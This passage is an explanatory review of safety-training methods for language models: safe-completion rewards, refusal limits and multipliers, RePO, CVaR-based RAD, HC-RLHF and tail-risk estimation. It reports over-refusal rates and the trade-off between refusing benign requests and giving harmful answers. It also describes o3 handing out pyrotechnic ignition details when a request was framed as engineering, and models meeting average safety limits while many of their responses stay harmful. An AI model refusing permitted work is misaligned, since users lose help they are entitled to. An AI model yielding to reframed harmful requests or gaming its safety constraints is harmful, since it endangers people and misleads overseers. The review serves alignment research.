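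### Safe-completion training

OpenAI multiplied the rewards for helpfulness and safety when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on the intent a prompt suggested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this fails. When a request read like an engineering exercise, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material, but it refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

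Safe-completion training scores the response instead of the prompt's intent. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance, and $h$ runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A response can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but the reward contains no such constraint, so their method treats safety as a joint objective. The reward has the same form as SORL's rule for positive rewards, and it needs no second rule because $h$ is never negative.

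The reward is zero for a severe violation, however helpful, and also for a safe response with $h = 0$. The product alone therefore doesn't favor a useless refusal over a dangerous answer. Indirect helpfulness fixes this by giving a good refusal a positive reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although these models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

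| Model | Responses rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automated grading of responses to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts gave similar results. In the controlled experiment, safe completion improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and kept it about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing.

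The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But partial help has its own risk, since the safe-completion model in the controlled experiment was slightly less safe than the refusal model on malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were minor.

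This is good evidence for judging responses instead of intent. It is weaker evidence for multiplying scores, because the safe-completion model also learned from different written examples before reinforcement learning began. A fair test of multiplying would keep those examples and replace $h \cdot s$ with a weighted sum or a limit.

### Limits and weights compared

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Han trained a small model that reads text and images under two limits: it could help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of benign ones. The baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The results below are averages over three seeds, on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 benign ones.

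| Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, with the scorer unchanged | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, with the scorer corrected | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected limits nearly halved the rate of harmful answers. Over-refusal rose by about three requests in a hundred, too few to measure the change precisely. For comparison, instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of benign requests.

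Han enforced the 10% limit on training prompts chosen for their difficulty, so it does not describe the rate users would see. On the test prompts, ordinary GRPO was already below 10%.

The correction was necessary because a limit depends on the scorer's average being right, and most scorers are built to rank responses. If the scorer overstates a rate by $b$, a multiplier that settles down enforces a true rate of

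$$\text{limit} - b.$$

Han's scorer put the average refusal rate on benign training prompts at 18% when the true rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, the measured rate could meet the 10% limit only if the true rate were −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, which pushed the model to refuse less and made the limit on harm harder to meet. Han removed most of the bias with a few hundred labelled responses.

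GRPO can also cancel the multiplier. For a harmful prompt, the reward with a multiplier $\lambda$ is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the response is harmful. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both the differences from the average and the standard deviation are proportional to $1+\lambda$, so a multiplier of 4 has the same effect as a multiplier of 0. When Han added the limits this way, the rate of harmful answers was 10.2%, no better than with no limits. The runs in the table avoid the problem by standardising each objective separately before weighting it.

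Fixed weights gave mixed results. In one run with a different scorer, the limit produced 7.6% harmful answers, and its multiplier rose to about 2 before settling at 1.42. A fixed weight of 2 did about as well, at 8.1%, but a fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, almost the same as no penalty. The stronger penalty early in the run may have caused most of the reduction in harmful answers, in which case the final multiplier is not a reliable way to choose a fixed weight. With the first scorer, a fixed weight of 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the corrected limit. These comparisons use one seed each, and in another test the effect of the same limit ranged from 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points between seeds.

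Other studies find that carelessly mixing safety and usefulness can harm both. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with ordinary GRPO had a safety error of 16.12% and an over-refusal rate of 25.60%. A method that separates safety from usefulness reduced these to 6.27% and 0.40% and raised reasoning accuracy from 63% to 68%. The method also restores safety signals that GRPO loses, so separation may explain only part of the gain.

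Reducing the weight on safety can make a model refuse fewer harmless requests, but it can also reduce safety more than a targeted method does. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which uses supervised training, halving the weight on harmful examples made the model more willing to answer harmless requests but lowered one safety score from 0.96 to 0.86. A method that removes refusal-related directions from the gradients reduced over-refusal by a comparable amount and lowered the score only to 0.95.

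### Severe answers behind a safe average

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) criticizes Safe RLHF for letting safe responses offset harmful ones. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are harmful. This cannot happen in the robot tasks, where costs are never negative. The problem resembles Szepesvári's two-state example, in which safe starts let the agent be less safe elsewhere, except that here an especially cautious reply to one user offsets a dangerous reply to another.

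Their method, RePO, applies the penalty to

$$\max\{0,\, C(x,y)\}$$

for each response. The average of this quantity can be zero only if every response is safe. When a response is already safe, RePO trains only on its helpfulness, so the model gains nothing by becoming even more cautious there.

They tested both methods on Llama3.2-3B, a small open model. Safe RLHF brought the average cost down to −6.92, well within the limit, but only 77% of its responses were safe. With RePO, 91% were safe. RePO also raised the average helpfulness score by 0.16, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 1.20. These safety rates come from the cost model used in training, so they could overstate the safety of both methods. GPT-4 rated 46% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 69% of RePO's.

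A designer can also limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average harm over a chosen fraction of responses, taken from the most harmful. In the earlier example, a limit of 0.2 on average harm across all responses allowed full instructions in 12.5% of them. The same limit on average harm in the worst tenth would allow full instructions in only 1.25% of all responses.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called RAD. RAD ranks the new model's and the original model's responses from safest to most harmful, compares their harm scores at each rank, and requires a minimum total improvement. The designer chooses how much each rank counts. With the weight on the most harmful responses, as in CVaR, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. This version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, and its average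 harm score was higher, even though its worst responses were less harmful.

The choice of weights matters because RAD's requirement counts only improvements. With equal weights and a required improvement of 10, the model could meet the requirement by lowering the cost of its safest half by 20, even if its worst responses became more harmful. In the experiments, 92% of the equal-weight version's responses were safe, which was no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had only a small advantage over Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. An independent judge preferred the CVaR version's responses 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's 25% of the time, and called the rest ties.

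*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, which addresses the risk that a model meets its cost limit by luck. The method trains the model with a stricter limit, then tests it on held-out prompts. Suppose the cost limit is zero, and 1,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The 95% upper bound on the true average is about 0.004, so the method rejects the model and returns no solution. With 4,000 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about −0.05 and the model would pass. The guarantee covers only average cost as the cost model measures it, so a model that passes can still occasionally give severely harmful answers.

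Training has little chance to correct such answers if the model rarely produces them, a problem that SB-TRPO also had as its robots became safer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes sampling low-reward responses more often, so that training can correct more of the rare failures. Rare failures are also hard to measure in testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, samples from them and reweights the results to match the original. It can estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, a service giving 10 million responses a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones.

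*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that limits on the worst outcomes worked for simulated robots in locomotion tasks, where many episodes were both safe and rewarding, but not in navigation tasks, where safe episodes earned little or were too rare. By analogy, a language model that can give useful partial answers should lose less helpfulness under a strict limit than one that can only comply or refuse.

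### Harm during training

Training a language model in a closed run is like training a robot in a simulator. If the model writes dangerous instructions, they usually go only to a scoring model, so developers can concentrate on the finished policy. Developers also need harmful responses to train a cost model. The text can still affect the people who label it, and Dai and colleagues held regular meetings to reduce their annotators' stress.

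Developers can also change the balance after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates a response.

Training an agent that can send emails, delete shared files or spend money on real systems is closer to training a robot outside the simulator. The agent may do damage before any scorer has seen its actions, and raising the multiplier at the next update will not undo that damage. Developers then need to restrict individual actions, for example by isolating the agent from outside systems, limiting its permissions or checking each command before it runs. Like a shield built from a model, these restrictions protect people only if the developers correctly understand what the agent can reach.
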